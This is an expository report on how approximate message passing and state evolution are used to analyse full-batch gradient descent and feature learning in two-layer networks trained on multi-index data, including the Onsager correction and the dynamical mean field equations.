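# Approximate message passing analyses of feature learning by gradient descent in two-layer neural networks

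## What is being trained, and what counts as learning a feature?

A neural network learns features when training changes its inner weights so that they respond to the aspects of the input on which the right answer depends. The simplest network in which this can happen has two layers. The first forms weighted sums of the input and passes each through a nonlinear function, and the second combines the results into a prediction. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower the error on a fixed set of examples. It is hard to calculate how much the network learns from a given number of examples, because after the first step the weights depend on the same examples that later steps use. Since about 2020, mathematicians and statistical physicists have obtained exact answers for large random data sets using approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose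 behaviour on random matrices they can predict.

### Data in which only a few directions matter

Each example consists of an input x, a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a label y. The input has no structure of its own. All the structure lies in the label, which depends on x only through its projections on k fixed directions:

y = h(z_1, …, z_k, ε), with z_r = ⟨u_r, x⟩.

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, the latent directions u_1, …, u_k are orthogonal unit vectors, ε is noise, and h is the link function. Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model when k = 1. The number k is small and fixed, while d may be in the thousands. Bruna and Hsu (2025) explain in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* that the model has a long history in statistics, and that machine learning researchers took it up because it turns "feature learning" into the definite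 task of estimating the map from x to the z's.

Two examples recur in this report. In phase retrieval, the label is y = z², which determines the size of the projection z but not its sign. In the second example, the label is a symmetric sum of two neurons, y = s(z_1) + s(z_2), so exchanging z_1 and z_2 doesn't change it. The talk *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), which shares its title with a paper discussed below, gives polynomials in a few projections and intersections of half-spaces as further examples.

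One can rotate the latent directions u_r among themselves and absorb the rotation into h, so without further assumptions the data can determine only the subspace these vectors span, not the vectors themselves. Learning the features therefore means learning that subspace.

### The network and its training step

The network has m hidden neurons. Neuron j has a weight vector w_j with d entries, and the prediction is

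f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j),

where σ is the activation function and ⟨w_j, x⟩ is the neuron's pre-activation. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, hold the output weights a_j and the offsets b_j fixed and train only the w_j. This is a real restriction, since practitioners train every layer, but it has a clear purpose: the w_j are the only place where the network can store a direction of input space, so any improvement must come from there. Physicists have long studied networks of this kind under the name of committee machines. The width m need not equal k.

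Given n examples and a loss function ℓ, such as half the squared difference between label and prediction, the empirical loss is the average of ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) over the n examples. Full-batch gradient descent uses all of them at every step. Writing out the derivative gives

w_j(t+1) = w_j(t) − (η/n) Σ_i r_ij(t) x_i, with r_ij = (a_j/m) ℓ′(y_i, f(x_i)) σ′(⟨w_j, x_i⟩ + b_j),

where η is the step size and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The formula has a simple reading. Every example adds a multiple of its own input vector to every neuron, and the multiple r_ij depends on how wrong the current prediction is. At the start each w_j is a random point on the unit sphere, independent of the data.

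### Overlap, weak recovery and the two errors

The overlap of a neuron with a latent direction u is |⟨w_j, u⟩| / ‖w_j‖, which is 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. A random starting vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so its overlap with u is typically about 1/√d, or 0.014 when d = 5,000. Training achieves weak recovery of u if some neuron reaches an overlap that stays above a positive constant as d grows. Even a small constant matters, because the difficult part is moving the overlap away from zero. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, point out that once the weights have weakly recovered the latent directions, known results show that on the order of d more samples are enough to learn the whole function to any desired accuracy.

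When there are several latent directions, weak recovery of the whole subspace requires a non-vanishing overlap with every direction in it, including combinations such as u_1 − u_2. Overlap with u_1 and u_2 individually is not enough. In the symmetric two-neuron example, suppose that every neuron ends up parallel to u_1 + u_2. Each neuron then has an overlap of 0.71 with both u_1 and u_2, but the network has learned nothing about u_1 − u_2, which gradient descent finds much later than u_1 + u_2.

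Training error is the average loss on the n training examples. Test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution, with the weights held fixed. Some authors use "generalisation error" for the test error, and others use it for the difference between the test and training errors. We call that difference the generalisation gap.

In phase retrieval, the test error can be calculated directly from the overlap. If a single neuron with activation σ(z) = z² and a unit weight vector has overlap ρ with the latent direction, its pre-activation and the true projection z are standard Gaussians with correlation ±ρ. The expected squared difference between prediction and label is then 4(1 − ρ²). Bruna and Hsu derive the general version, in which the test error of a matched single-index model depends only on the overlap. The slope of 4(1 − ρ²) is −8ρ, which is close to zero at a random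 start, so the gradient of the test error towards the latent direction is very small until the neuron already has some overlap with it.

A falling training loss is not evidence that the network has learned a feature. Montanari and Wang note that even when gradient descent has made no progress on any latent direction, the weights still adapt to the training examples and overfit them to some extent.

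### Why the number of samples should grow in proportion to the dimension

A k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space takes about kd numbers to specify, and each example supplies one label, so learning the subspace should take on the order of d examples, and no fewer. Bruna and Hsu show that about kd/ε² examples suffice to estimate the subspace to error ε. Their method lays a fine grid over all possible subspaces and chooses the one under which the data are most likely. This search is infeasible in high dimension, so the result shows only that the examples contain enough information to estimate the subspace. It leaves open whether gradient descent can do so.

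The simplest practical estimator of u is the average of y_i x_i over the sample. When y = z, this average has a component of length about 1 along u, plus random error of squared length about d/n spread over the other directions. Its overlap with u is therefore 1/√(1 + d/n), which is 0.30 for n = d/10, 0.71 for n = d, and 0.87 for n = 3d. The overlap depends only on the ratio δ = n/d, and most of the change happens when δ is neither very small nor very large. In phase retrieval, where y = z², the same estimator fails at every fixed δ because the average of z²·z is zero. Some targets therefore need a different estimator even though they have the same number of parameters.

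This is why the analyses use the proportional regime, in which n and d go to infinity while n/d tends to a constant δ. The width m and the number k stay fixed. Random quantities such as the overlap after t steps then converge to deterministic values that depend on δ. The problem is much easier if n grows faster than d. *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that as n/d increases, the weights come to follow gradient descent on the test error and the generalisation gap closes. When n/d stays constant, the gap is typically of order one.

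Whether real training happens at a constant ratio of examples to input dimensions depends on the model. Han and Imaizumi report between about 1 and 9 examples per input dimension for three image classifiers trained on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, which fits the regime well. For the language model GPT-3, they report 300 billion tokens and at most 25 million dimensions, a ratio of at least 12,000, which is closer to the easy end.

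Two older approaches take the width to infinity instead. In the lazy limit, also called the neural tangent kernel limit, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters, and its features stay at their random initial values. This limit is useful for studying whether gradient descent can fit the training set and how well the resulting predictor generalises. It cannot show feature learning, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that it often overestimates how much data a network needs. In the mean-field limit, a smaller output scale forces the weights to move substantially, and one tracks the distribution of the neurons. This limit is the right tool for studying how neurons arrange themselves around the latent directions, but Han and Imaizumi object that it yields no useful formula for the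 test error. With fixed width and fixed δ, one can ask how many samples per dimension a particular network needs and by how much its training error understates its test error.

Fixing a network's width does not guarantee that its features move during training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns a target made of three neurons. The weight vectors grew and clustered around the three target directions when the output multiplier was 0.1. They barely moved when it was 30, though the loss still fell.

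### What goes wrong when training uses the same data twice

The first gradient step is easy to analyse, since the starting weights are independent of the data. The trouble begins when an example meets the weights that it has just helped to change. Take a single neuron with a_1 = 1 and b_1 = 0, and write r_i for the coefficient of example i in the first step. After that step the pre-activation of example i is

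⟨w(1), x_i⟩ = ⟨w(0) − (η/n) Σ_{j≠i} r_j x_j, x_i⟩ − (η/n) r_i ‖x_i‖².

The vector in the first term does not depend on example i, so this term has the same distribution as the pre-activation of a new input. The second term is the inner product of x_i with example i's own contribution to the weights. Since ‖x_i‖² is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians, it is very close to d, so the second term is close to −(η/δ) r_i, which does not shrink as d grows with δ fixed.

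Suppose d = 5,000 and n = 15,000, so that δ = 3. The inner product of x_i with any other input is about 71 in size, and after division by n it contributes about 0.005, up to the factors η and r_j. The example's own contribution is 5,000/15,000, or one third. The other 14,999 contributions have random signs and add up to roughly 0.58. The example's own contribution is thus comparable to the combined noise from all the others, but unlike that noise it depends systematically on the label y_i. With the squared loss, it moves the neuron's output on x_i towards y_i. The network has partly memorised the example, which is why the training error falls below the test error. Dandi and colleagues give the same argument with a loss that is summed over the examples instead of averaged. This removes the factor 1/δ from the example's own contribution, but the difference is only a convention for the step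 size.

In the second step, an example also affects its own pre-activation indirectly, through the other examples. In the first step, example i shifted the pre-activation of every other example j by an amount proportional to ⟨x_i, x_j⟩/n. This changes the coefficient with which j enters the second step, and j's input vector in turn overlaps with x_i. Each indirect contribution is of order ⟨x_i, x_j⟩²/n², or about d/n². Because the squares are all positive, the n contributions do not cancel as terms with random signs would, and their sum is again of order d/n = 1/δ. Over t steps, these effects pass through longer chains of examples. One can no longer treat the sum over examples in the gradient as an average of independent terms, as the calculation for the first step does.

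Drawing new examples at every step removes this problem, because the current weights are then independent of the examples. Each pre-activation is Gaussian, and the overlaps determine its correlation with the latent projections. A few overlaps are then enough to predict the next step. Saad and Solla built a theory of two-layer networks on this fact in the 1990s, and Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, still work with one-pass training, partly on the grounds that large language models see most of their inputs only once or twice. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, note that under weak assumptions the generalisation gap vanishes as long as training revisits no data, so a one-pass theory cannot describe overfitting. Dandi and colleagues also doubt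 that one-pass training on real data is really one-pass, since real data sets contain many near-duplicates. They present this as plausible but do not test it, though it weakens the case for treating reuse as a special situation.

Reusing data can also help the network learn features. Before a neuron can make progress on a new latent direction, its pre-activations must become correlated with the true projections. Dandi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The weight vector can gain a component along a latent direction, or along the training input x_i itself, whose label already carries information about the projections. Only the first is possible with fresh data. Self-contact makes the second possible, so an analysis that ignored it would be wrong about both the amount of overfitting and the set of features the network can learn.

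An exact theory has to include all the effects, immediate and delayed, that a training example has on its own later pre-activations through earlier gradient steps. In the limiting equations that Montanari and Wang use, the pre-activation of a typical training example at step t is a Gaussian variable minus a memory term. The memory term is 1/δ times a weighted sum of that example's own earlier gradient coefficients, where the weights measure how strongly a perturbation at one step persists at a later one. Proving these equations correct requires separating the Gaussian variable from the memory term at every step, which approximate message passing does by subtracting the memory term as it arises.

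## How does approximate message passing keep every iterate Gaussian?

Approximate message passing (AMP) alternates between multiplying a vector by a fixed random matrix and applying a function to each coordinate of the result. Many algorithms do this, but AMP also subtracts a multiple of an earlier vector at every step, which cancels the effect of reusing the matrix. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009) introduced AMP in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* to recover a vector with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries. They predicted its error with a simple recursion called state evolution, based on heuristic arguments and simulations. The probabilist Erwin Bolthausen presented the idea behind the proof of state evolution in September 2009, for a set of equations in the theory of disordered magnets. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of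 message passing on dense graphs*, extended his argument to a large class of algorithms, including the one for sparse vectors.

### The iteration for a symmetric matrix

The argument is easiest to follow for a symmetric n × n matrix A. Its entries on and above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with mean 0, and their variance is 1/n off the diagonal and 2/n on it. The starting vector v(0) is independent of A and has entries of order one. Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2021), in *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, write the iteration in essentially this form:

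h(1) = A v(0), v(t) = f_t(h(t)), h(t+1) = A v(t) − b(t) v(t−1).

The function f_t acts on each coordinate separately, and b(t) is the average of the derivative f_t′(h_i(t)) over the n coordinates. The subtracted vector b(t) v(t−1) is the Onsager correction.

Following a single coordinate shows where the correction comes from. Coordinate j of h(1) contains the term A_ji v_i(0), which came from coordinate i. At the next multiplication, coordinate i receives the sum of A_ij f(h_j(1)) over all j. Since A_ij = A_ji, each term of this sum contains, to first order, a contribution of about A_ij² f′(h_j(1)) v_i(0) from coordinate i itself. Each contribution has size 1/n, but the squares A_ij² all have the same sign, so the n contributions add up to about the average of f′ times v_i(0), which does not shrink as n grows. By the same mechanism, the network's output on a training example in gradient descent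 depends on that example's own earlier contribution to the weights.

Approximate message passing takes its name from ordinary message passing, an older way of avoiding this echo. In ordinary message passing, each coordinate sends a separate number to every coordinate with which it shares a matrix entry, and computes that number without using what it received from the recipient. This takes a lot of computation because it requires one message per matrix entry. Bayati and Montanari give a heuristic derivation of AMP from this scheme. The messages leaving a coordinate differ by only about 1/√n, but replacing them all with a single number causes an error that remains in the limit. Keeping the differences to first order produces the Onsager correction.

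### An example: the cube

Let v(0) be the vector whose entries are all 1, and let f(x) = x³. Each coordinate of h(1) = A v(0) is the sum of one row of A, so it is very nearly a standard Gaussian. To find coordinate i of A f(h(1)), write h_j(1) = s_j + A_ij, where s_j is the sum of the entries of row j other than A_ij. For j different from i, the s_j do not involve row i at all. Expanding the cube gives

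Σ_j A_ij (s_j + A_ij)³ = Σ_j A_ij s_j³ + 3 Σ_j A_ij² s_j² + smaller terms.

Given the s_j, the first sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance equal to the average of s_j⁶, which tends to 15, the sixth moment of a standard Gaussian. The second sum approaches 3 times the average of s_j², and since that average tends to 1, the sum tends to 3. The remaining terms vanish as n grows, so without a correction the entries of A f(h(1)) have mean 3 and variance 15.

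If the second multiplication had used a fresh, independent matrix, the mean would have been 0 and the variance 15. The Onsager coefficient b(1) is the average of 3h_i(1)², which tends to 3, so AMP subtracts 3v(0). This removes the mean and leaves the variance at 15.

In this step, omitting the correction would only have shifted every entry by the same amount, because v(0) is constant. In the next step, it would make the entries non-Gaussian. The coefficient b(2) is the average of 3h_i(2)², or 45, and the correction is 45 times v(1), the cube of h(1). After the subtraction, h(3) is Gaussian with variance 15 · 15³ = 50,625. Without it, the entries would be the sum of this Gaussian and 45 times the cube of an independent standard Gaussian. The second part has variance 45² · 15 = 30,375, more than a third of the total, and its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's, so adjusting the mean and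 variance could not make a Gaussian description correct.

### The state evolution theorem

State evolution is the recursion that produced the numbers 15 and 50,625. Suppose the mean square of the entries of v(0) tends to τ²(1). Define

τ²(t+1) = E[f_t(G_t)²], where G_t is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ²(t).

A longer version also gives the covariances between different steps. The covariance of G_{s+1} and G_{t+1} is E[f_s(G_s) f_t(G_t)], with v(0) in place of f_0. Each covariance depends only on earlier ones, so one can compute them all in turn without generating a large matrix.

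The theorem concerns the list of numbers (h_i(1), …, h_i(t)) that belongs to coordinate i. For every fixed t, and for a suitable test function ψ,

(1/n) Σ_i ψ(h_i(1), …, h_i(t)) → E[ψ(G_1, …, G_t)] as n → ∞.

Every iterate is Gaussian in the sense that, as n grows, a histogram of its n coordinates approaches a bell curve with the predicted variance, and a scatter plot of two iterates approaches the predicted joint distribution. The test function must be pseudo-Lipschitz, meaning that its slope grows no faster than a fixed power of its arguments. Squares and products satisfy this condition, so the theorem covers inner products between iterates.

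Feng and colleagues prove this under the following assumptions:

- The matrix A is Gaussian and independent of v(0) and of any side information, a second vector on which the functions f_t may depend.
- The entries of the side information have a limiting distribution, and certain moments of v(0) stay bounded. The averages of products between v(0) and functions of the side information also converge.
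- Each f_t is Lipschitz, so |f_t(x) − f_t(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|.
- No f_t is constant in its first argument, and the derivative f_t′ is continuous except on a set of probability zero.

The Lipschitz condition is the one that matters most for neural networks. The common activation function max(0, x) satisfies it despite having a kink, but its derivative σ′, which appears in the gradient's coefficients r_ij, violates it because it jumps from 0 to 1. The cube also violates the condition because its slope is unbounded. The Lipschitz theorem therefore doesn't cover the example above, but other results do. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, 2019) proved state evolution for all functions that grow no faster than a polynomial, under a stronger moment condition on the measurements. Functions with jumps are still being studied, for example in *On the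 State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers* (2026).

Feng and colleagues show that AMP has the same limiting variance at each step as an imaginary procedure that draws a new matrix every time and has no correction term. With the correction, each AMP iterate taken alone therefore behaves in the limit as if the matrix were new. However, successive iterates of the imaginary procedure are independent in the limit, while those of AMP generally have non-zero covariances. A calculation that treated the data as new at every step would thus get the relation between two training times wrong, even with the correction.

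Iterative soft thresholding, a standard method for recovering sparse vectors, differs from AMP only in lacking the Onsager correction term. Bayati and Montanari point to numerical studies showing that it behaves very differently from AMP and that state evolution does not describe it, even for very large matrices.

### The first two steps of the proof

Because v(1) depends on A, the product A v(1) is not a Gaussian matrix times an independent vector. Bolthausen handled this dependence by considering the distribution of A given everything the algorithm has computed so far, rather than the distribution of v(1) given A.

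This is tractable because the algorithm uses A only through products such as A v(0), which are linear in the entries of A. Given linear observations of a Gaussian vector, one can rotate the coordinates so that the observations fix the first few. The remaining coordinates are independent of those, so they keep their original distribution. Conditional on the observations, the vector is therefore a known vector plus a fresh Gaussian vector in the unobserved directions.

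The same holds for a matrix. In the first step, v(0) is independent of A, so h(1) = A v(0) is Gaussian, with variance ‖v(0)‖²/n in each coordinate, apart from a negligible term along v(0). Once h(1) is known, the conditional form of A is

A = [h(1) v(0)ᵀ + v(0) h(1)ᵀ]/‖v(0)‖² − γ v(0) v(0)ᵀ/‖v(0)‖² + P A′ P.

Here γ = ⟨v(0), h(1)⟩/‖v(0)‖², A′ is a new independent copy of A, and P is the projection onto the directions perpendicular to v(0). Multiplying this expression by v(0) gives h(1). The known part has rank at most two, and the rest of A is still random.

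The second step multiplies this matrix by v(1) = f_1(h(1)). Given h(1), the vector v(1) is fixed, so A′ is independent of it. The product is

A v(1) = α h(1) + β v(0) − αγ v(0) + P A′ P v(1),

with α = ⟨v(0), v(1)⟩/‖v(0)‖² and β = ⟨h(1), v(1)⟩/‖v(0)‖².

The first term is a multiple of h(1), which is already Gaussian. The last term is Gaussian because A′ is fresh. In the third term, γ is a single Gaussian number with variance 2/n, so that term disappears in the limit. This leaves β v(0), the one term that could spoil the Gaussian form. Its coefficient is the average of h_i(1) f_1(h_i(1)) divided by τ²(1). Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts, states that

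E[G f(G)] = Var(G) · E[f′(G)]

for a Gaussian G with mean 0. Hence β tends to E[f_1′(G_1)], which is the limit of b(1). Subtracting b(1) v(0) removes exactly the non-Gaussian part, and this is the reason why the Onsager coefficient is an average derivative.

The variance is also correct. The term α h(1) contributes α²τ²(1), the mean square of the part of v(1) parallel to v(0), and the fresh term contributes the mean square of the perpendicular part. By Pythagoras' theorem, these add up to the mean square of v(1), which converges to E[f_1(G_1)²] = τ²(2).

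In the cube example, α is the average of h_i(1)³, which tends to 0, so h(2) consists almost entirely of fresh randomness. The coefficient β is the average of h_i(1)⁴, which tends to 3, the same value as the average of 3h_i(1)² in the direct calculation.

### From two steps to any fixed number

Suppose the algorithm has already computed A v(0), …, A v(t−1). Split the next vector into v(t) = Σ_s α_s v(s) + v_⊥, where s runs from 0 to t−1 and v_⊥ is perpendicular to all the earlier vectors. The earlier steps determine the product of A with the first part. By the definition of the iteration, it equals

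Σ_s α_s [h(s+1) + b(s) v(s−1)],

where the correction for s = 0 is zero. For the perpendicular part, the conditioning argument gives a fresh Gaussian vector plus a combination of the earlier v's. Stein's lemma, in its version for two correlated Gaussians, supplies the coefficients of this combination:

A v_⊥ ≈ A′ v_⊥ + b(t) v(t−1) − Σ_s α_s b(s) v(s−1).

When one adds the two products, the old corrections cancel. The result is

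A v(t) ≈ Σ_s α_s h(s+1) + A′ v_⊥ + b(t) v(t−1),

and the iteration subtracts the last term. What remains is a combination of earlier Gaussian iterates and a fresh Gaussian vector, so h(t+1) is Gaussian too.

This calculation also shows why AMP needs only one earlier vector in its correction, even though A v(t) contains the effects of every past multiplication by A. The corrections at earlier steps already account for the older effects. A single term is enough because f_t depends on h(t) alone. If f_t also depends on earlier iterates, as it does when weights accumulate gradients over time, AMP must subtract a separate term for each of them.

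The induction must establish several other facts along with the Gaussian form. Bayati and Montanari track the inner products between iterates, bounds on their moments, and an empirical version of Stein's lemma. They also show that v_⊥ never becomes negligible. If it did, the vectors v(0), …, v(t−1) could become almost linearly dependent, and small errors in the inner products would then produce large errors in the coefficients α_s.

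### Why overlaps concentrate

The proof repeatedly replaces random numbers such as β with constants, which is valid because each of these numbers is an average over coordinates. Given the earlier steps, coordinate i of h(t+1) is a known number plus coordinate i of A′ v_⊥, and the coordinates of A′ v_⊥ are nearly independent Gaussians with the same variance. An average over n such terms obeys a law of large numbers, even though the known parts differ across coordinates. The moment bounds in the induction keep a few very large coordinates from dominating the average.

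For the cube, β is the average of n fourth powers, each with mean 3 and variance 96. It typically differs from 3 by about 0.14 when n = 5,000 and by about 0.014 when n = 500,000. The overlap between two weight vectors, or between a weight vector and a latent direction, is also a sum over coordinates, so it too fluctuates less as n grows.

The projections P in the conditional formula also have little effect. They remove the fresh Gaussian vector's components along the few vectors that the algorithm has already used. A Gaussian vector has n components of similar size, so removing t of them changes the average over coordinates by order t/n.

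These estimates hold for a fixed number of steps as n goes to infinity. Errors from each step carry into the next, so the number of steps one can take at a given n needs separate analysis, which a later section covers along with long training runs. The argument also depends on Gaussian entries, because for other distributions a linear observation can change the distribution along the unobserved directions.

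### Data matrices, several neurons and labels

A training set gives a rectangular matrix X, whose n rows are the inputs x_i, and the network has m neurons. Two changes adapt the iteration to this case. Multiplication by X alternates with multiplication by its transpose, and each iterate becomes a matrix with one column per neuron:

P(t) = X V(t) − Q(t−1) B(t)ᵀ, Q(t) = g_t(P(t)),

H(t+1) = (1/n) Xᵀ Q(t) − V(t) C(t)ᵀ, V(t+1) = f_{t+1}(H(t+1)).

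V(t) has d rows, one for each input coordinate, and its columns serve as weight vectors. P(t) has n rows, one for each example, and holds the corrected pre-activations. The functions act on each row separately, so they can mix the m neurons of a single example but cannot mix examples. The coefficients become m × m matrices. C(t) is the derivative matrix of g_t averaged over examples, and B(t) is 1/δ times the derivative matrix of f_t averaged over input coordinates. There are now two corrections because information can return to an example through the weights or to a weight through the examples.

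One step of gradient descent shows the link with training. If Q(0) holds the gradient coefficients, the new weights are the old ones minus η times (1/n) XᵀQ(0). Their derivative with respect to H(1) is −η for each neuron, so B(1) is −η/δ times the identity matrix, and X V(1) = P(1) − (η/δ) Q(0). The second term is each example's contribution to its own pre-activation, which direct calculation gave earlier. AMP removes this term and keeps the Gaussian part P(1), whereas gradient descent retains both.

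In the limit, each row of P(t) is a Gaussian vector with covariance V(t)ᵀV(t), whose entries are the inner products of the weight vectors. Each row of H(t+1), multiplied by √d to bring it to order one, is Gaussian with covariance E[q qᵀ]/δ, where q is a typical row of Q(t). Bayati and Montanari, like Feng and colleagues, scale the matrix differently, which moves the factor 1/δ from one covariance to the other.

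Javanmard and Montanari (2013) extended the symmetric theorem to iterates with several columns. The rectangular theorem follows from this extension if we place the data matrix in an off-diagonal block of a larger symmetric Gaussian matrix and use functions that set the irrelevant coordinates to zero at alternate steps.

The labels need more care. Side information has to be independent of the matrix, but y_i depends on x_i through the latent projections. Conditioning resolves this too. Let U be the d × k matrix whose columns are the latent directions, and treat Z = XU as the first linear observation. Given Z, the data matrix is

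X = Z Uᵀ + X′ (I − U Uᵀ),

where X′ is a fresh Gaussian matrix. The labels are functions of Z and the noise, so they are independent of X′ and can serve as side information in an iteration that uses X′.

With this decomposition, the pre-activation of neuron j before any reuse of the data is the signal Σ_r ⟨u_r, w_j⟩ z_r plus independent Gaussian noise. The component of (1/n) XᵀQ along u_r is the average of z_r times the gradient coefficient. State evolution then tracks both the means, which are the components along the latent directions, and the covariances.

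Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020), in *The estimation error of general first order methods*, use labels of this kind for a single latent direction, with Lipschitz functions and Gaussian data. They also require the label to grow at most linearly with the latent projection z and the noise. Their theorem therefore covers phase retrieval when the label is |z|, but not directly when it is z², which grows faster than linearly.

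The conditioning argument itself does not require the Onsager correction. Montanari and Wang apply it to the complete path of gradient descent in a two-layer network. Given the weights and gradient coefficients up to step t, they write the data matrix as

X = P_F X′ P_W + X (I − P_W).

P_W is the projection onto the input directions perpendicular to the latent directions and to all weight vectors up to step t. P_F is the projection onto the directions in the space of examples perpendicular to the gradient coefficients of the earlier steps. The gradients also give products of Xᵀ with the coefficients, but these add no further known part, because each gradient is proportional to the difference between two successive weight vectors and so already lies in the space that the weights span.

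The known part stays small as long as the number of steps is fixed. With two latent directions, ten neurons and twenty steps, it involves at most 2 + 10 · 21 = 212 input directions and 200 example directions. If d = 5,000 and n = 15,000, the data are still a fresh Gaussian matrix on the remaining 4,788 input directions and 14,800 example directions, even though every gradient step used all 15,000 examples.

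## How is ordinary gradient descent turned into message passing?

Gradient descent does not subtract an Onsager correction, so its pre-activations keep the memory term and state evolution does not apply to them directly. However, one can analyse an AMP algorithm that subtracts this term at every step, then add the term back to recover what gradient descent computes. Celentano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this works for a large class of algorithms.

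### Adding back what AMP subtracts

The class consists of general first-order methods. These algorithms may multiply by the data matrix or its transpose and apply functions to each row of the results separately. The functions can use all earlier iterates, the labels and any side information. The class includes gradient descent, accelerated gradient methods and nonlinear versions of power iteration, but not Newton's method, which solves a linear system built from the data at every step.

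The first two gradient steps show how the change of variables works. Take a single neuron with a_1 = 1 and b_1 = 0, and suppose for now that the labels are independent of the inputs. Write r(v) for the gradient coefficient of an example with pre-activation v, leaving its label out of the notation. Gradient descent is then

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/n) Xᵀq(t), with q(t) = r(Xw(t)).

The starting pre-activations p(0) = Xw(0) are Gaussian. When AMP multiplies q(0) by the transpose, it also subtracts a correction:

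h(1) = (1/n) Xᵀq(0) − c_00 w(0),

where c_00 is the limit of the average of r′(p_i(0)) over the examples. Solving for the gradient and substituting it into the update gives

w(1) = (1 − ηc_00) w(0) − η h(1).

The new weights are a known function of the starting weights and the Gaussian vector h(1). As the previous section showed, the pre-activations are then Xw(1) = p(1) − (η/δ) q(0), where p(1) is the next AMP iterate.

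The second step brings something new. The coefficients q(1) = r(p(1) − (η/δ) r(p(0))) depend on two Gaussian vectors, so AMP subtracts a correction for each:

h(2) = (1/n) Xᵀq(1) − c_11 w(1) − c_10 w(0).

Here c_11 is the average derivative of q_i(1) with respect to p_i(1), and c_10 is its average derivative with respect to p_i(0). By the chain rule, c_10 is −η/δ times the average of r′ at step 1 multiplied by r′ at step 0. Solving for the weights and multiplying by X once more gives

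w(2) = (1 − ηc_11) w(1) − ηc_10 w(0) − η h(2),

Xw(2) = p(2) − (η/δ) [q(1) + (1 − ηc_11) q(0)].

The last line shows how an example's influence on itself changes over time. The older contribution, q(0), is multiplied by 1 − ηc_11 because the second gradient step has acted on the weights that contain it. The most recent contribution, q(1), has no such factor. If the loss curves upwards on average, c_11 is positive and a small step shrinks the older contribution, which grows instead if c_11 is negative.

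Later steps can be converted recursively, because the corrections at step t involve only functions defined at earlier steps. At every step t, the pre-activations of gradient descent are a fixed function of p(0), …, p(t), applied to each example separately, and the weights are a fixed function of w(0) and h(1), …, h(t), applied to each input coordinate separately. This is an exact identity at every n and d. It would hold with arbitrary constants in place of the c's, because the conversion adds back whatever AMP subtracts. The Onsager values are needed only to make the p's and h's Gaussian in the limit.

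The standard state evolution theorem allows each function to use only the latest iterate, but these functions use the whole history. Celentano and colleagues therefore fix the final step t and have AMP track a matrix with one column for each iterate up to t. Columns not yet computed contain zeros. Javanmard and Montanari's theorem for iterates with several columns then applies, provided that the number of columns stays fixed as n grows, so the reduction covers only a constant number of gradient steps. The same reduction also gives a bound on the accuracy of every first-order method, which a later section uses.

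### The limiting equations

Applying state evolution to the rewritten algorithm gives a complete description of gradient descent in the limit, which physicists call dynamical mean field theory (DMFT). It consists of two random processes:

- Θ(t), with m entries, describes a typical input coordinate. Its entries are the weights that the m neurons give to that coordinate at step t, multiplied by √d.
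- V(t), also with m entries, describes the pre-activations of a typical training example. (The letter follows Montanari and Wang, and no longer stands for AMP's weight matrix.)

Montanari and Wang take the equations for gradient descent from Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*. With the step size written out, they are

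V(t) = W(t) − (η/δ) Σ_{s<t} R_θ(t,s) r(s),

Θ(t+1) = Θ(t) − η Σ_{s≤t} R_ℓ(t,s) Θ(s) − η R_ℓ(t,∗) Θ_∗ + η G(t).

The star marks quantities related to the latent directions. W_∗ contains the example's k latent projections, so the example's label is y = h(W_∗, ε). Θ_∗ contains the entries of the k latent directions at the coordinate, again multiplied by √d. The vector r(s) contains the example's m gradient coefficients at step s, computed from V(s) and the label. W(t) and G(t) are Gaussian with mean 0.

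Two covariance kernels, C_θ and C_ℓ, determine these Gaussian variables:

C_θ(t,s) = E[Θ(t)Θ(s)ᵀ] = E[W(t)W(s)ᵀ],

C_θ(t,∗) = E[Θ(t)Θ_∗ᵀ] = E[W(t)W_∗ᵀ],

C_ℓ(t,s) = E[r(t)r(s)ᵀ] = δ E[G(t)G(s)ᵀ].

Two response kernels, R_θ and R_ℓ, measure how a small change at one step affects a later one:

R_θ(t,s) = (1/η) E[∂Θ(t)/∂G(s)],

R_ℓ(t,s) = E[∂r(t)/∂W(s)], R_ℓ(t,∗) = E[∂r(t)/∂W_∗].

In the equation for the example, W(t) is the pre-activation that the current weights would produce on a new input. The sum after it is the memory term. At step s, the example moved the weights by an amount proportional to r(s), and R_θ(t,s) is how much of that movement remains at step t.

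In the equation for the weights, R_ℓ(t,t) is the average derivative of the gradient coefficients, and it pulls the weights towards zero or pushes them away. The terms with s < t arise because earlier weights affected the training examples' earlier coefficients, which still influence their current ones. G(t) is the sampling noise in the gradient, and its variance is proportional to 1/δ. The latent directions enter the weights only through the remaining term, the signal R_ℓ(t,∗) Θ_∗, so if R_ℓ(t,∗) is zero at every step, the overlaps stay at zero.

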